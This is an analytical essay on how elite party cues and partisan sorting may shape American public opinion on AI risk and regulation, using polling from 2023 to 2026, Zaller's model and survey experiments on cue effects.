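# What party cues and partisan sorting predict for American opinion on AI risk

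## Party cues, sorting and what counts as opinion on AI risk

Party is a good predictor of Americans' opinions on most prominent political issues. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* compared Democrats with Republicans on 24 issues in polls from about 2003, 2013 and 2023. In the most recent polls, the parties differed on all 24. The gaps were widest on health care, global warming and the environment, gun laws, abortion and the role of the federal government.

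By contrast, Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of concern about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported a July poll of 1,001 registered voters, commissioned by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank. In it, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, a difference within the margin of error. Other polls found Republicans more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a risk to civilization, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Republicans were also more likely to think regulation of AI would go too far, by 39% to a quarter of Democrats, according to figures from the Pew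 Research Center, a polling organization, cited in Governing (2023).

Gallup chose its 24 issues because politicians were already fighting over them, which partly explains the contrast with AI. Its older figures are more informative. There was almost no partisan gap in 2003 on whether the federal government had too much power, and still little gap in 2013 on whether foreign trade is an economic opportunity. Both gaps were substantial by 2023. If an issue has no partisan gap, the parties may just not have fought over it yet.

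Political scientists usually explain partisan divides by saying that politicians divide first and voters follow, picking up signals about where their party stands. What do the models behind that explanation predict for American opinion on AI risk, given what politicians said and did from 2023 to 2026? And how could we tell from polls whether voters were starting to divide?

### The basic terms

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent party figure about which position that party's supporters should take. President Trump gave one on September 13, 2026, when he called dire warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

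The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it. Its sign depends on which answer one counts. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap of −18 points. The gap in distrust was +18 points, with 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusting the country to do so.

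Partisan sorting means that people's opinions come to match their party more closely, whether or not opinions overall become more extreme. Suppose that 30 of 50 Democrats and 30 of 50 Republicans want stricter rules for AI. If ten more Democrats came to want them and ten Republicans stopped wanting them, the total would still be 60, but the partisan gap would grow from 0 to 40 percentage points. Polarization is the movement of opinions toward opposite extremes. It would occur if people who want somewhat stricter rules came to want a ban on advanced AI, while people who want somewhat looser rules came to want no rules at all. If this happened equally in both parties, the partisan gap would not change.

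National totals can therefore hide opposite shifts within the parties. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2023, and 50% in 2025. Anderson and Bishop found that over those two years the Republican share fell by 9 points, to 50%, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%. The Republican share was about 13 points higher than the Democratic share in 2023 and about 1 point lower in 2025. On this question, party and opinion were less closely aligned in 2025 than in 2023, which is the reverse of sorting.

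Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. AI's salience can be very low even among people who are frightened of it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a mid-2026 poll in which 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Political awareness is how much a person notices and understands about politics, and it determines how many cues reach that person. A Republican who follows the news has probably heard Trump dismiss the warnings about AI, while an equally loyal Republican who ignores the news may never learn that he did.

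### Whose signals count

Party elites here are people whom voters associate with a party: officeholders, candidates, and the prominent donors and commentators allied with them. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi 2026) describes a clear cue from the 2026 midterm campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate it. Republican voters could hear conflicting cues. Elon Musk gave more than $400 million, the most of any donor, and supported Republican candidates, yet Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* lists him among the backers of a slowdown in AI development that Trump rejected. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed the slowdown, but he is not a party elite, since neither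 party's supporters look to Anthropic to learn where their party stands.

Political spending does not always give voters a party cue on AI. Two rival groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through affiliated super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns). Curi notes that their advertisements largely left AI out, so viewers learned whom to support but not where either party stood on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, instead ran advertisements in four states attacking the Republican record on AI. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, describe Democrats as using anxiety about AI to rally support for the next presidential race.

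Voters are likely to rely on such signals because few people can judge whether a new AI system might escape its developers' control, or whether a licensing rule would prevent it. Finding out what a trusted politician thinks takes much less effort. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration opinion, summarizes research showing that cues are more likely to work when an issue is complex, when people know little about politics, and when the cue seems close to what they already believe. The paper also cites evidence that citizens often disagree with experts when a politician they favor does. That matters for AI because in September 2026 the experts included the heads of the leading companies and the politician was the president.

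The same summary reports, however, that Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, who reviewed this research in 2002, thought it unclear how much people use cues and how well cues replace knowledge. Another problem is that people who know little about politics need cues most but are the least likely to hear them. The political scientist John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model addresses this problem.

For some years there were few party cues on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties and attributed it partly to the lack of established partisan cues. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, so the survey is weak evidence by itself. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance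 of AI* (2025), however, found that local Republican policymakers supported regulation less than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023, although by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported it too.

### The opinions that polls measure

Opinion on AI risk covers how dangerous people think AI is, how fast they want it to develop and how strictly they want government to regulate it. Pollsters ask about these separately, and also about trust in AI companies and the government.

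| Opinion | What a typical question asks |
| --- | --- |
| General concern | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? |
| Fear of extinction | Could AI end the human race, or how much does that possibility concern you? |
| Pace of development | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? |
| Support for regulation | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? |
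| Trust in companies | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? |
| Trust in government | How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? |

The wording matters even within one row. In April 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that earlier questions in the survey had primed people, so YouGov reordered the questions, added eight other possible causes of extinction and got 46% again. Three months later the think tank's poll asked whether AI could eventually pose such a threat, and 76% of voters agreed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, more than twice the share who had called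 extinction likely in Jain's poll that summer. These figures should not be read as a trend, because calling a disaster possible, being concerned about it and thinking it likely are different opinions. A partisan gap on one need not appear on the others.

A partisan gap can open on one of the six opinions and not another because the questions make people think of different things besides AI. Trust in government is the clearest case. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, under Biden, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 74% and 61%. Gallup observes that Americans generally view conditions more favorably when their own party holds the presidency, and a question about "the U.S. government" invites a judgment of whoever runs it. The gap,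 measured as Democrats minus Republicans, moved from −16 to +13 points. That is a large change but a poor example of sorting, because party predicted the answer about as well before it as after.

Trust in companies fits the definition better. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no partisan gap in 2024 on whether companies would develop AI responsibly, but a 12-point gap in 2026, with Democrats more doubtful. Axios (2026) reported a similar change in OpenAI's reputation score, which was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. By contrast, the question about general concern names no president, company or law, and the parties were equally concerned in June 2025.

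Answers to questions about AI's pace depend on the possible drawbacks of a slowdown. When the question mentioned no drawback, 63% of adults told Pew in February 2026 that AI is advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. In the Politico poll, people split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters especially valued keeping the lead. But mentioning China does not always weaken support for caution. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, with Democrats choosing it more often than Republicans.

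The parties have long disagreed about the size of government, so their voters could differ on AI regulation without any party cue about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in early 2026 that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points despite majority agreement in both parties. When asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. Much of that gap is loyalty to a candidate, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were wider. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same," more than on any of the other seven policy areas, which suggests that many voters did not yet see it as an issue that separates the parties.

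### From ChatGPT to the 2026 midterms

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on some AI development, and that October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Trump repealed it when he returned to office in January 2025 and, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), replaced it with a more optimistic order about American dominance in the field. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption (federal law overriding or blocking state law). The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Despite that vote, Trump directed the attorney general in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws (MeriTalk, 2025). In their opinion essay *As the US Midterms Approach*,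 Sanders and Schneier (2026) credit this order with clarifying how the country's political factions line up on AI. On March 20, 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law that would include preemption, and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released her own 291-page draft at the same time, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on September 12, and Trump rejected the idea the next day. The midterm elections took place on November 3, after a campaign in which some candidates and advocacy groups had made AI policy an issue.

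## How party cues change opinions, and how large the effect on AI should be

### The receive-accept-sample model

In Zaller's receive-accept-sample model (*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, 1992), a politician's message affects a voter's answer to a pollster in three steps.

The voter has to receive the message, which means noticing and understanding it. The voter then accepts or rejects it, depending partly on predispositions, which are lasting values or loyalties such as attachment to a party. But people only resist a message because of a predisposition if they can tell that the two conflict. A loyal Republican who hears a warning about AI without realizing that it came from a Democrat has no partisan reason to dismiss it. Political awareness therefore exposes people to more messages but also makes them better at rejecting the ones from the other side.

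Zaller thought that most people have no settled opinion on most issues. Over the years they have accepted many messages, some of which conflict, and when a pollster calls they sample from these, answering from the few that come to mind. A voter who believes both that AI threatens jobs and that China must not get ahead could answer a question about slowing AI down either way, depending on which belief the question brings to mind.

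The first two steps give the chance that a message changes someone's opinion:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose Republican leaders call the danger from AI exaggerated, Democratic leaders call it real, and voters in both parties start out undecided. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Political awareness | Receive each message | Accept own party's message, if received | Accept other party's message, if received | Adopt own party's view | Adopt other party's view |
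| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |
| High | 90% | 30% | 5% | 27% | 4.5% |

Among highly aware voters, 27% of Democrats and 4.5% of Republicans come to think the danger is real, a partisan gap of 22.5 points. The gap is 7.5 points at middle awareness and only 1 point at low awareness. If each group makes up a third of the electorate, the overall gap is about 10 points, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the most aware third. When the parties split, the most aware voters divide first. Voters of middle awareness are the most likely to adopt the other party's view, because they hear a fair amount about politics but often don't notice who is on which side.

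If the leaders of both parties call the danger real, every voter hears that view from leaders they trust. In each party, at least 6%, 15% and 27% of the three groups then adopt it. Concern rises, especially among the most aware voters, and the partisan gap stays at zero.

Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, when most leaders of both parties supported the war, support increased with political awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By the end of the decade, the leaders had split, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most aware.

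### When a party's own leaders disagree

Republican leaders disagree about AI, whereas the example assumed that each party's leaders agree. Trump dismisses the warnings, while Florida governor Ron DeSantis and others have tried to pass safeguards in their states. A small extension of Zaller's model predicts how this division affects Republican voters.

Let *r* be the chance that a voter receives a message from the voter's own party, and *a* the chance that the voter accepts it. Let *p* be the share of the party's messages that play down the risk, so that 1 − *p* is the share that warn of it. Messages that play down the risk then move a share *r* × *a* × *p* of the party's voters toward less concern, and warnings move a share *r* × *a* × (1 − *p*) toward more. The net shift toward less concern is the difference:

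net shift = *r* × *a* × *p* − *r* × *a* × (1 − *p*) = *r* × *a* × (2*p* − 1)

If all of the party's messages play down the risk, *p* is 1 and the shift is the full *r* × *a*. If three quarters of them do, the shift is half as large. If the messages are evenly divided, *p* is one half and the net shift is zero, whatever the level of awareness (*r*).

The model therefore predicts little change in Republicans' average opinion as long as their leaders are about evenly divided. If Democratic leaders mostly warn about AI, *p* is close to 0 and Democratic voters should become more concerned, with the most aware changing their opinions most. The partisan gap would then grow, almost entirely because of the change among Democrats.

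A net shift of zero does not mean that no Republican changes position. Some may follow Trump while others follow DeSantis, which would divide the party's voters without moving their average. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports a difference of this kind. In May, Trump voters who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first, even if China developed AI faster. The two groups may have differed before any politician spoke about AI, so the poll is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. More direct support comes from a 2020 study by Alexander Agadjanian, which found that conflicting information from within a party weakens the effect of its cues, according to Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*

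The formula counts a remark by Trump and a remark by a state legislator equally, and it assumes that reassurance persuades people as well as warnings do. Experiments described below suggest that both assumptions are wrong. The formula also ignores the other party's messages, which can have their own effect. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula 2020) argues that cues from Democratic politicians on climate change caused a backlash among Republicans, who have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. If AI worked the same way, a loud Democratic campaign against it could make Republicans less worried even while their own leaders disagreed. Trump's dismissals could likewise make Democrats more worried.

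### How far Trump's cues move Republicans

Survey experiments on cues usually put the cue in the question itself, so everyone in the treated group receives it. In the formula's terms, they set *r* to 1 and measure *a*.

Donald Trump is an unusually good subject for such experiments because he has taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) used his positions on issues including abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*. A control group gave its opinions without hearing about Trump. A second group read that he had taken a liberal position, such as saying he supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour, and a third read that he had taken a conservative one. People who knew little about politics, strong Republicans,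 people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

The experiment gave everyone the cue, so its finding that people who knew little followed it most is compatible with Zaller's model, in which the most aware people divide first. Outside a survey, many of the people who would follow Trump most readily never learn what he thinks.

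Barber and Pope then tested whether people resist cues on issues that matter to them. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the election, they asked the same people for their positions and randomly added a liberal position from Trump, a conservative one, or nothing. They scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Switching sides moves a person by 2 on this scale, so an effect of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching. The table gives the effects on Republicans as the equivalent number of people switching per 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

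| Position attributed to Trump | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | 16 points toward Trump (8.5 to 23) | 11 points (6.5 to 15.5) |
| Conservative | 3 points (−4 to 10) | 9 points (5 to 13.5) |

Caring about an issue made Republicans less willing to follow Trump to the left and more willing to follow him to the right. Opposition to regulating business is a traditional conservative position, so the second row is probably the better guide to how much Trump can change Republican opinion on AI regulation. It suggests an effect of 3 to 9 points on those who hear the cue. Preemption is harder to classify, since Republicans have often defended the powers of the states against the federal government.

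These results don't support expecting party cues on AI to be especially strong just because few voters rank it among their top issues. Barber and Pope found that responses to cues varied with how much each individual cared about an issue, but found no such effect for the issue's importance to the public as a whole. A Republican who cares deeply about AI may respond quite differently from one who has hardly thought about it, however important the public considers it.

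Barber and Pope also acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were following Trump or their party. An experiment that the polling firm Public First ran for Politico in October 2025 helps separate the two. According to Newsmax (2025), 2,051 adults compared hypothetical bills described only by their measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, and by whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed them. The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed, but only $27 for one that Republicans endorsed without him. The typical MAGA voter would also turn down a tax break if Trump and Republicans opposed it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

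On this evidence, Democrats follow their leaders about as readily as Trump voters follow Trump. People who had voted for Kamala Harris would accept $61 in extra taxes for a bill that Democrats endorsed, close to the $65 for Trump voters. Newsmax presents the results as showing that Republicans are almost twice as loyal as Democrats, but it compares the $65 with the tax cut of at least $33 a month that Harris voters would need to support a bill that Trump endorsed. The $33 measures hostility to Trump, not loyalty to Democrats, so there is no reason to give Democrats a much smaller *a* in the formula.

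The dollar amounts can't be converted into percentage points of opinion on AI. They probably also overstate the weight of an endorsement, since Public First deliberately left out the substance of the bills and gave people little else to judge by. They are more useful for comparing messengers. If Trump's endorsement is worth $65 and other Republicans' is worth $27, it takes about 2.4 messages from other Republicans to cancel one from Trump. Suppose Republican voters hear Trump play down AI risk exactly as often as they hear other Republicans warn of it. If every message counts equally, *p* is one half and Republican opinion shouldn't move. If messages are weighted by the dollar figures, *p* is 65 / (65 + 27), or about 0.71, and Republicans move about 40% as far as they would if the whole party agreed with Trump. When a president takes one side, his party is therefore less evenly divided than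 a count of its officeholders suggests.

### Smaller effects in real news

Most people come across Trump's view of AI in news articles that also describe the policy, the companies and the critics, not in a sentence attached to a survey question. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues*, prepared two versions of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. Representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in all, read them and gave their opinions. The cues had mostly modest effects. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* contrasts this with the larger effects in many earlier experiments, which used artificial and simplified cues.

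One reason may be that real articles tell readers something about the policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes the usual theory that people use party cues as mental shortcuts when they lack either detailed knowledge or the will to analyze a complicated issue. Earlier studies had trouble separating these two explanations. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, ran two large experiments to do so. They found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

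In an example from the London School of Economics (LSE 2019), Democrats were willing to follow their party to either side of a choice between sales and income taxes until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from the poor. Cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was obvious.

A split between party leaders should affect opinion on specific AI bills more than general concern about AI. Voters have little information about specific bills besides party cues, and the ideological direction of some proposals is unclear. But they can draw on their own experience of chatbots, their jobs and their children's schools when deciding whether they are more concerned than excited about AI.

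Party cues may also be weaker when people think money is behind them. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people were significantly less likely to follow their party if they also read that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind its position. The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, and opponents of its candidates had a strong incentive to publicize that. Republicans who believe that AI companies bought their party's support for preemption should be less likely to follow the party on it, as should Democrats who suspect the same of their own party.

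Each of these experiments measures only part of how party attachment affects opinion. Coppock (2025) makes this point in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, a critical review of the book *The Power of Partisanship*. He reanalyzed the book's experiments and found that when a party supported a policy, its own voters supported it more and the other party's voters supported it less. He accepts those estimates but argues that they don't show how stronger partisanship affects political and everyday life.

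A cue experiment can show how a Republican's opinion of AI changes after hearing where Trump stands, but it can't show what the same person would think if they weren't a Republican and had different friends, news sources and beliefs about government. A cue effect of 3 points is therefore compatible with the 24-point gap between the parties in early 2026 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, since these other differences could have caused most of the gap.

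### Experiments on AI

A limited search found no experiment that told randomly chosen people where a party or its leader stands on AI risk or regulation and then measured their own opinions on it, though it did find several similar studies.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI without party labels. The survey ran in October and early November 2024 and covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of automation and AI, while a control group read nothing. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and 64% of the control group said they should. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and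 the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement, which combined the two, raised it by 4.0 points.

The statements' effects did not differ significantly by country or political ideology. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Zaller's model implies this result for messages without a party label, because people have no cue to resist them. This suggests that politicians' arguments about AI bring voters closer together when voters can't tell which side is speaking.

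The results also show that the divided-party formula needs correcting. If reassurances and warnings were equally persuasive, the balanced statement should have had no effect, but on these figures a warning moves about 2.6 times as many people as a reassurance. About 72% of a party's messages would have to be reassuring for the two to cancel out. Trump's extra influence on Republicans pushes the other way by a similar amount, so an evenly divided party may stay roughly where it is. This calculation is very rough because it combines a three-country experiment about jobs with an American one about taxes.

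*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* found a similar asymmetry. In its experiment, misinformation made people in all partisan groups think vaccines more harmful, but corrections made them think vaccines less harmful only if the source belonged to their own party. Warnings about AI are not misinformation, but they may also persuade people across party lines. If so, Trump could reassure many Republicans about AI but hardly any Democrats.

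Party cues can affect how people feel about a particular AI product. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception that each of them held. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with Trump or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were more likely to dislike. That version made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. It also lowered trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information by 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to about 4 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Trust in a chatbot's facts is very different from opinion on AI risk, but the effect is similar in size to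 those of Trump's conservative cues.

Another experiment tested the reverse effect, whether a politician's position on AI changes what voters think of the politician. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against preemption. Each respondent was told about a candidate whose party (Democratic or Republican) and position on AI were assigned at random, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. People are not very good at predicting their own votes, as Toscano and Stone accept, but the result suggests that Republicans don't simply adopt whatever position on AI their candidates hold.

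*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomized whether people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates, but this cue concerned the party's conduct. The outcomes included support for an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI systems. In one group of 1,477 people who much preferred the Republican Party, 41% favored a halt. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is even less directly relevant. It is scheduled for August to November 2026 and has people reflect on their economic or other identities before they divide $100 among four organizations.

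Finally, *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, shows how a party label might affect opinion on preemption. The poll covered 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. On an early question that named no party, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans would let states make their own AI laws, a gap of 10 points. A later question said that Republicans wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill and that Democrats opposed this. On that question, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans opposed including it, a gap of 33 points.

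We can't attribute all of the extra 23 points to the label, because the later question also mentioned military funding, national security and economic growth, and the wordings weren't randomly assigned. A question near the end is slightly more informative. It named no party and offered a choice between a single national standard and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The federal minimum was chosen by 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. This 23-point gap between the parties was more than twice the first one, perhaps because people had learned from the intervening questions which party was on which side. It would be easy to test the label's effect properly by asking random halves of a sample the same question with and without the party names.

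### From cue effects to a shift in public opinion

To estimate the population-wide shift, the formula multiplies the share of people who hear the cue by its effect on them (*r* × *a*), then by 2*p* − 1 to account for division within the party.

Data on exposure are harder to find. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. About 40% had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation, and 25% had looked for a political leader's position on it. Those figures cover three countries and predate most of the American political fight over AI, so exposure in late 2026 was probably higher. But people can read an article about AI without learning where their party stands.

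The table combines these figures with the effects that Barber and Pope found for Trump's cues among Republicans. The low case uses the 3-point effect of a conservative cue on Republicans who didn't care about the issue, and the middle case uses the 9-point effect on those who cared very much. The high case uses the 16-point effect, the largest they found. The 80% exposure in the high case is an assumption. All shifts are in percentage points.

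| Case | Share who hear the cue | Effect on those who hear it | Shift if the party is united | Shift if three quarters of messages agree | Shift if the party is evenly divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25% | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Middle | 40% | 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| High | 80% | 16 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 0 |

The middle case seems the most reasonable for opinion on AI regulation. The effect on general concern about AI seems likely to be nearer the low case, because voters can base that concern on more than cues. Skytte found modest effects, which is a reason not to expect the high case from ordinary news coverage.

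If Democratic leaders are united in warning about AI while Republican leaders are evenly divided, the partisan gap would grow by 3.6 points in the middle case, entirely because Democrats shift. If both parties unite on opposite sides, it would grow by 7.2 points. Because Democrats make up 45% of adults, their 3.6-point shift in the first scenario would raise the national figure by only 1.6 points.

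These are the effects of hearing a cue once, and they may not last. Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect of their statements on policy preferences at the follow-up, though Trump's election in the meantime may have outweighed them. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* cites a study of opinion editorials in which about half of the initial change remained up to a month later. It also suggests that party cues may fade faster than arguments because people give them less thought. Zaller's last step gives a reason to expect fading, because a cue in a survey question is at the front of someone's mind for a few minutes and then competes with everything else they have heard.

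However, politicians repeat their cues. Suppose that a united party's voters hear its cue every month, that each round moves 3.6% of them, and that half of the accumulated effect disappears before the next round. The total rises toward 3.6 + 1.8 + 0.9 + …, or 7.2 points for one party and 14.4 points for the gap between two united parties. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who are easiest to persuade will already have moved in earlier rounds. But it shows how cues with small effects in experiments could produce large partisan gaps over several years, and why we shouldn't expect a single speech by Trump to do so.

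The middle case's 3.6-point change would be hard to detect in most polls. With 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans in each of two polls, the margin of error on a change in the partisan gap is about 10 points. Detecting a 3.6-point change takes about 3,000 people from each party in each poll. Among highly aware voters, perhaps 90% of whom hear the cue, the same 9-point effect would produce a shift of about 8 points, and 600 people from each party in each poll would be enough to detect it.

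## How voters sort on a new issue, and which party disputes AI has joined

### The same opinions, rearranged by party

Party cues widen the partisan gap by changing people's opinions, but a gap can also open without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 100 voters, 50 in each party, who place themselves on a scale from 1 (government should leave AI alone) to 5 (government should control AI strictly). The table shows how many voters choose each position before and after sorting.

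| Position | All voters, before and after | Democrats before | Republicans before | Democrats after | Republicans after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Sorting leaves overall opinion unchanged. The average is still 3 and there are still 10 people at each extreme, so no polarization has occurred. But the share choosing 4 or 5, which was 30% in both parties before sorting, is now 52% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans, a gap of 44 points.

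The variance of opinion (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1.2 both before and after sorting. Before sorting, knowing someone's party doesn't help predict their opinion. Afterwards, the difference between the Democratic average of 3.64 and the Republican average of 2.36 accounts for 0.41 of the 1.2, or about a third.

Two kinds of change could have produced this table. Eleven Democrats who wanted AI left alone and eleven Republicans who wanted strict control might have changed their opinions. Or the same 22 people might have kept their opinions and changed parties. Ordinary polls taken before and after would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a pollster has to interview the same people twice, which is called a panel study.

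### Opinion change, party change and replacement

Voters also die and young people join the electorate, so a change in the partisan gap can have three parts: opinion change, party change and replacement. One can measure each part by starting with the old electorate and making one kind of change at a time. The next table starts with the same 100 unsorted voters, but fewer of them move.

| Change | Democrats who want strict control | Republicans who want strict control | Partisan gap | Added to the gap |
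| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0 | |
| Opinion: 3 Democrats come to want strict control and 3 Republicans stop wanting it | 18 (36%) | 12 (24%) | 12 | 12 |
| Party: 2 Republicans who want it become Democrats and 2 Democrats who don't become Republicans | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 20 | 8 |
| Replacement: 5 voters in each party die, and their successors include 2 more Democrats who want it | 22 (44%) | 10 (20%) | 24 | 4 |

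The three parts always add up to the total change, but their sizes can depend on the order of the changes. The total here matches the real 24-point gap in an early 2026 poll on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The poll can't show how much each part contributed to that gap, or how much of the gap existed before ChatGPT's release.

By a rough estimate, replacement and party change can't have contributed much since 2023. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so three years of new adults make up 4% to 5% of an adult population of more than 260 million. Even if the partisan gap were 20 points wider among these new adults than among the people they replaced, replacement would have added only about 1 point to the overall gap.

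Few people are likely to change party over AI when only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues, as Jain reported in 2026. If a quarter of those voters disagreed with their own party about AI and half of these switched, both generous guesses, only 0.75% of each party's voters would switch. That would add 1.5 points to the gap between the parties. So when a 12-point gap opens in two years, as it did on trust in AI companies between 2024 and 2026, most of it probably comes from people changing their opinions. The main complication is that people also change party for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who leaves the Republican Party over the cost of living, for example, can change the gap without changing their opinion of AI companies.

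The best-known research on sorting also suggests that opinions will change. In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), Matthew Levendusky argued that as politicians moved apart, voters could see more easily what each party stood for and adopted their own party's views. When people's party and ideology conflicted, they more often changed their ideology than their party.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel studies of campaigns in which an issue suddenly became prominent. Voters who disagreed with their candidate on that issue mostly learned where the candidate stood and then adopted the same position, rather than deserting the candidate as we would expect if policy views drove votes. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, many supporters of George W. Bush came to support his plan for investing some Social Security money in the stock market.

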